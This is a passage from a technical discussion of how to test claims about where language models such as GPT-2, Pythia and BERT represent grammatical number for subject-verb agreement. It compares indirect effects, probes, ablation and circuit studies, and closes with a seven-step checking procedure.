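An experimenter could also compute the NIE for a single direction instead of for neurons, using the kind of replacement that Boguraev and colleagues used across languages. They could then compare this effect, on new prompts, with the joint effect of the best 1, 10 and 100 coordinates at the same layer and position. The comparison would show how much of the apparent spread of agreement over neurons comes from the choice of axes.

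## Checking a claimed location against other methods

A high point on a layer-wise curve invites the conclusion that the model represents grammatical number in that layer. "Represents" can mean four things here, and each needs its own test:

| Claim about number in a layer | Test |
|---|---|
| A probe can read it there | Train a classifier to predict singular or plural from the layer's vectors |
| Changing it there changes the verb | Insert values from the swapped prompt |
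| The model fails without it | Remove it from the layer and measure agreement |
| The layer computes it | Show that the layer's output contains number information that its input lacks |

The NIE provides evidence about the second claim, one neuron at a time. It also partly supports the first, because a neuron can have an effect only if its value differs between the singular and plural runs. It can't establish the third claim, because the model may get the same information from another source. It also can't establish the fourth, because residual connections can carry a value up from a lower layer.

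"Athlete" and "athletes" have separate entries in the embedding table, so a probe at the subject can learn to tell singular from plural from the embeddings alone. High probe accuracy at the subject in layer 18 is therefore not evidence that layer 18 computes or uses number.

Yao and colleagues tested where Pythia-1B computes grammatical number. They replaced the output of one feed-forward block at the subject with its average over many prompts, then measured the model's loss on the correct verb. In the first layer, this raised the loss by 0.82, which is equivalent to dividing the verb's probability by about 2.3. In the sixth layer, it made almost no difference. They suggest that the first block may construct the number signal and that later components move it.

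But the loss compares the right verb with the whole vocabulary, not just with the wrong verb form. If the first block mainly helps the model identify the noun, removing its output could make every suitable verb less likely without affecting agreement. Measuring the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities after the same removal would help distinguish an effect on agreement from this more general one.

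### Why the match with parsing probes is weak

Finlayson and colleagues described the upper-middle peak of their long-range curves as being in line with earlier results from structural probes, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. A structural probe learns a matrix B such that, for any two words with vectors h₁ and h₂,

‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ number of steps between the words in the dependency tree

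A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The mother behind the cars approves", "mother" and "approves" are one step apart, despite the three words between them. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers.

"The mother behind the cars approves" and "The mothers behind the cars approve" have the same syntax tree, so swapping the subject's number changes none of the distances that the probe learns to predict. A neuron that encoded only the tree would have the same value in both runs, and therefore an NIE of zero, while a neuron that encoded only number would not help the probe. The NIE and probe curves could therefore peak in the same layer even if the two methods relied on entirely different neurons.

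The probe's score and the NIE curves also cover different positions. The score averages over word pairs throughout a complete sentence, while the curves probably come from the subject alone. They could still be indirectly connected, since a model may need the sentence's structure to send the subject's number to the right place. But then the structure should be available before the number moves, so the two peaks needn't coincide.

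Probe performance doesn't reliably peak in the upper-middle layers. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models and found that the structural probe's best layer was usually in the first half of the network. Their curves for GPT-2 Small and XL closely matched earlier ones, so the difference probably isn't due to a faulty probe.

Across these models, probe scores had no clear relation to accuracy on subject-verb agreement. The fitted slope was slightly negative, and the structural probe's score explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe recovered the link between subject and verb in difficult agreement sentences. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases. If the probe found the link in half of the sentences, its results would match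 the model's half the time even if the two were unrelated.

The only significant correlation was for pronouns such as "themselves", and a control casts doubt on it. Agarwal and colleagues trained another probe to recover similarities between word meanings, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. Its score was highly correlated with accuracy on irregular verb forms, although the probe had learned nothing about syntax. A good probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the information the probe recovers. These comparisons are between models, though, so they don't rule out a correlation across layers within one model.

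Probes are a particularly poor check on long-range agreement, because *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they become less accurate as dependencies get longer or more deeply nested. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared how well a probe and the model's own probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probe did much worse than the probabilities in small models, by up to 13.4 percentage points, but slightly better in some large ones. A probe may therefore miss grammatical information that a model the size of GPT-2 Small uses.

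Comparing single peaks is also difficult. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, measured how two changes to a clause affected the probe distance between the same two words. The two effects did not peak at the same layer in any of their 13 models, so they report the share of layers that show each effect instead of relying on the peak layer. The same summary would suit NIE curves, whose peaks are often broad.

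### When BERT connects subject and verb

*Derivational Probing* (2025) relates structural probes to agreement more directly, by comparing sentences that BERT gets right with those it gets wrong. It measures how much the probe's score S improves as each layer is added, and averages the layer numbers with these improvements as weights:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / Σ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)]

The expected layer is an average of the layers where the score rises, weighted by the size of each rise, so it can fall on a layer where the score doesn't change. If the score rises by 0.3 at layer 4, by 0.1 at layer 8 and nowhere else, the expected layer is 5.

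In BERT, links inside phrases appeared in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. The study then tested 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", with "avoids" in the ungrammatical version. The 12-layer BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and the 24-layer BERT-large in 983. In the failures, BERT-base connected the verb to its dependents earlier than usual, and BERT-large connected them later. The study concludes that this connection is best made within a certain range of layers.

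This conclusion rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. The published error bars show how results vary when the probe is retrained, not how much they depend on those few sentences. It's also unclear whether the failures are about agreement. A sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities of all its words, each masked in turn, so words other than the verb can change which sentence scores higher. One of the failures shown is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", where both nouns before the verb are plural, so no attractor could have led the model to prefer "avoids".

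In GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth, so the order found in BERT can't explain the shape of GPT-2's NIE curves.

### Readable information that a model may not use

A more direct test is to read a variable with a probe, then remove it and see whether the model can still do its task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The main task was completing sequences of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the last bracket still open.

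Probes could partly decode each position's nesting depth, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position.

Sharma and colleagues conclude from another test that attention probably uses this information, even though the model seems to store and ignore it. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it could read. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They had trained the probes on the final layer's output, where information may remain after attention has used it. Whether a model appears to need a variable can therefore depend on where the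 experimenter removes it.

A small agreement experiment used sentences with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases with nouns of random number, and a final marker where the model had to give the verb's number. Four copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, were 99.2% to 99.4% accurate, however many attractors there were. A probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, including on sentences outside the training distribution. A probe for the attractor count failed on such sentences, with an R² of −12.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

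Sharma and colleagues describe this as another case where a probe can read a variable that the model doesn't use. But the model clearly uses the subject's number, since the task can't be done without it. The unused variable would have to be the attractor count, and for that they report a probe result but don't test whether removing the information changes the model's output.

To find where the model retrieves the number, they copied vectors from a correct run into a corrupted one. Copying the embedding restored none of the preference for the right answer, and copying the vector after the second layer's attention restored all of it. They conclude that this attention block retrieves the number. If they copied the vectors at the final marker, as in the bracket task, the architecture guarantees both results, as it does at the last word of a long-range prompt in GPT-2. They make this point in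 their appendix about the full recovery in the bracket models.

Blocking attention gives better evidence. When the second layer's attention from the marker to the subject was blocked, accuracy fell to chance in three of the four copies. The fourth copy also got some of the information through the first layer, and failed only when both routes were blocked. All four had the same architecture, task and accuracy, so their behaviour would not have revealed this difference.

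Chen and Chin replaced the representation of a sentence's main verb with one from another sentence, and this changed the probe distances between later words. The representation is therefore causally active, meaning that it affects other representations. They leave open whether it also affects the model's choice of words, which is what an NIE measures.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measure the second and third claims on a common scale. They start from the agreement gap G, the average log ratio of the probabilities of "is" and "are". For singular prompts, a good model has a positive G, and for their plural counterparts a negative one. They then define two quantities for any neuron, head or group of these:

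necessity = (G_singular − G_ablated) / G_singular

sufficiency = (G_singular − G_patched) / (G_singular − G_plural)

G_ablated is the gap on the singular prompts after mean ablation, which replaces the component's values with their averages over many prompts. This usually disrupts the model less than setting the values to zero. G_patched is the gap after replacing the component's values with those from the plural prompts. For a single neuron, sufficiency is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, both on the logit scale.

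The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose two neurons are both 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, so each averages 0, and G is 3 for singular and −3 for plural prompts. Later layers might follow the sign of the neurons' sum, with G = 0 if the sum is zero. Or they might show a preference only when both neurons have their full values and agree. Changing just one neuron then gives these results:

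| Rule in the later layers | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign of the sum | 50% | 0% |
| Require both neurons at full value | 50% | 100% |

The neuron's natural indirect effect would be the same under both rules. Only ablation shows that the neuron is necessary under the second rule but not the first.

Necessity and sufficiency agree for the circuit of 18 neurons and one head in Pythia-1B. Mean ablation of the circuit lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%, and sufficiency was 83%. Using every neuron in the same blocks and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised these figures only to 83% and 88%. After the circuit was ablated, the right verb was still about twice as likely as the wrong one, so the model has other sources of number information.

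Yao and colleagues also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other neurons in those blocks with values from different sentences. The gap was 3.54 when the other sentence's subject had the opposite number and 3.68 when it had the same number, so those neurons evidently contribute little. Within the head, one direction out of 256 accounted for essentially all of its effect.

They had chosen the circuit partly by hand, on a small vocabulary, so its performance on other material matters more than usual:

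| Change to the prompts | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| 13 new subject nouns | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | 85% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Two adjectives before the attractor | 88% |
| An adverb just before the verb | 42% |

The circuit failed on prompts ending in an adverb, but the model's own preference stayed strong, so the model must have used something outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase. If so, the claim that Pythia-1B uses these neurons in its last two layers to turn number into a verb form would be true of "The guard near the doctors" but mostly false of "The guard near the doctors often".

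### How much the location varies between training runs

The same study followed ten copies of the 24-layer Pythia-410M with different random seeds, and Pythia-1B, through training. At each stage, it estimated how many of the highest-ranked neurons at the subject were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. In Pythia-1B, the estimate fell from 555 at step 2,000, when the model had already learned agreement, to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end of training.

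In the eight copies of Pythia-410M that trained without serious disruption, the final count ranged from 6 to 58. The other two had sudden rises in their training loss, and one of them ended with 255. The claim that larger versions of GPT-2 spread agreement over more neurons therefore warrants caution, because there is only one trained model of each size, and models of the same size can differ nearly tenfold.

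The attention head that carried the most number information also differed between copies. At the end of training, it was in a layer from 16 to 23, counting from 0, and in six of the ten copies it wasn't the head that had carried the most at step 2,000. Median accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 91.7% between step 2,000 and the end of training.

### A circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 Small

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* tests a set of heads by replacing the output of every other head with that head's output on a randomly chosen prompt. For prompts such as "Alice", a search that added heads one by one found a set of 12 heads, out of 144, that gave an accuracy of 0.65. The full model scored 0.70 in this test and 0.63 on the same kind of prompt in another of the study's tests, so the 12-head circuit performs about as well as the full model.

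But all of these prompts have a singular subject, so a set of heads that always favoured "walks" would do well without responding to number. On prompts with plural subjects, such as "Alice and Bob", an enlarged set of 23 heads reached 0.53, close to guessing, while the full model reached 0.88.

The study suggests that plural agreement may depend partly on the feed-forward blocks, which it did not search. But it disrupted only attention heads, so those blocks could still contribute. The missing information more likely passed through heads that the search left out. The study acknowledges that adding heads one at a time can miss combinations that work only together.

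The most influential head was in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. In the same model, Finlayson and colleagues had found that zeroing a first-layer head had the strongest effect, and Lepori and colleagues had found an agreement circuit in the attention block of layer 6. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different prompts and different tests. But they show that a claim about which layer of GPT-2 handles agreement means little unless it specifies the test.

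### A checking procedure

Someone who has found a group of neurons with high NIEs in one layer can check the location in seven steps, starting with those that take the least effort. Each step can reveal a different error.

1. Measure the selected neurons again on new prompts, some of them with new nouns and verbs. Neurons that reached the top by chance will lose most of their effect, and neurons tied to particular words will lose it when the words change.
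2. Report the average logit shift beside the average relative change. If a layer stands out only on the ratio scale, a few prompts with extreme ratios may have produced the peak.
3. Repeat the replacement at the subject, at the last word and at the words between them. This catches the mistake of reading a falling curve as the loss of number information when the information has only moved to another word.
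4. Replace the whole group at once, and compare it with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Individual scores can miss neurons that duplicate one another, and can make a group look important when its members cancel out.
5. Set the group to its average values and measure agreement again. A group that can change the verb may still be one the model doesn't need, and this is the step that shows it.
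6. Use a control task that the subject's number shouldn't affect, such as the choice between "is" and "has". If the neurons shift this choice as much as the one between "is" and "are", they influence verbs in general and aren't specific to number.
7. Repeat the search in a copy trained from another seed, or in another model if no copy exists. Compare the layer and the size of the effect, not the neurons' index numbers, which have no common meaning across separately trained networks. A location that appears in only one copy is a fact about that training run, not about the architecture.
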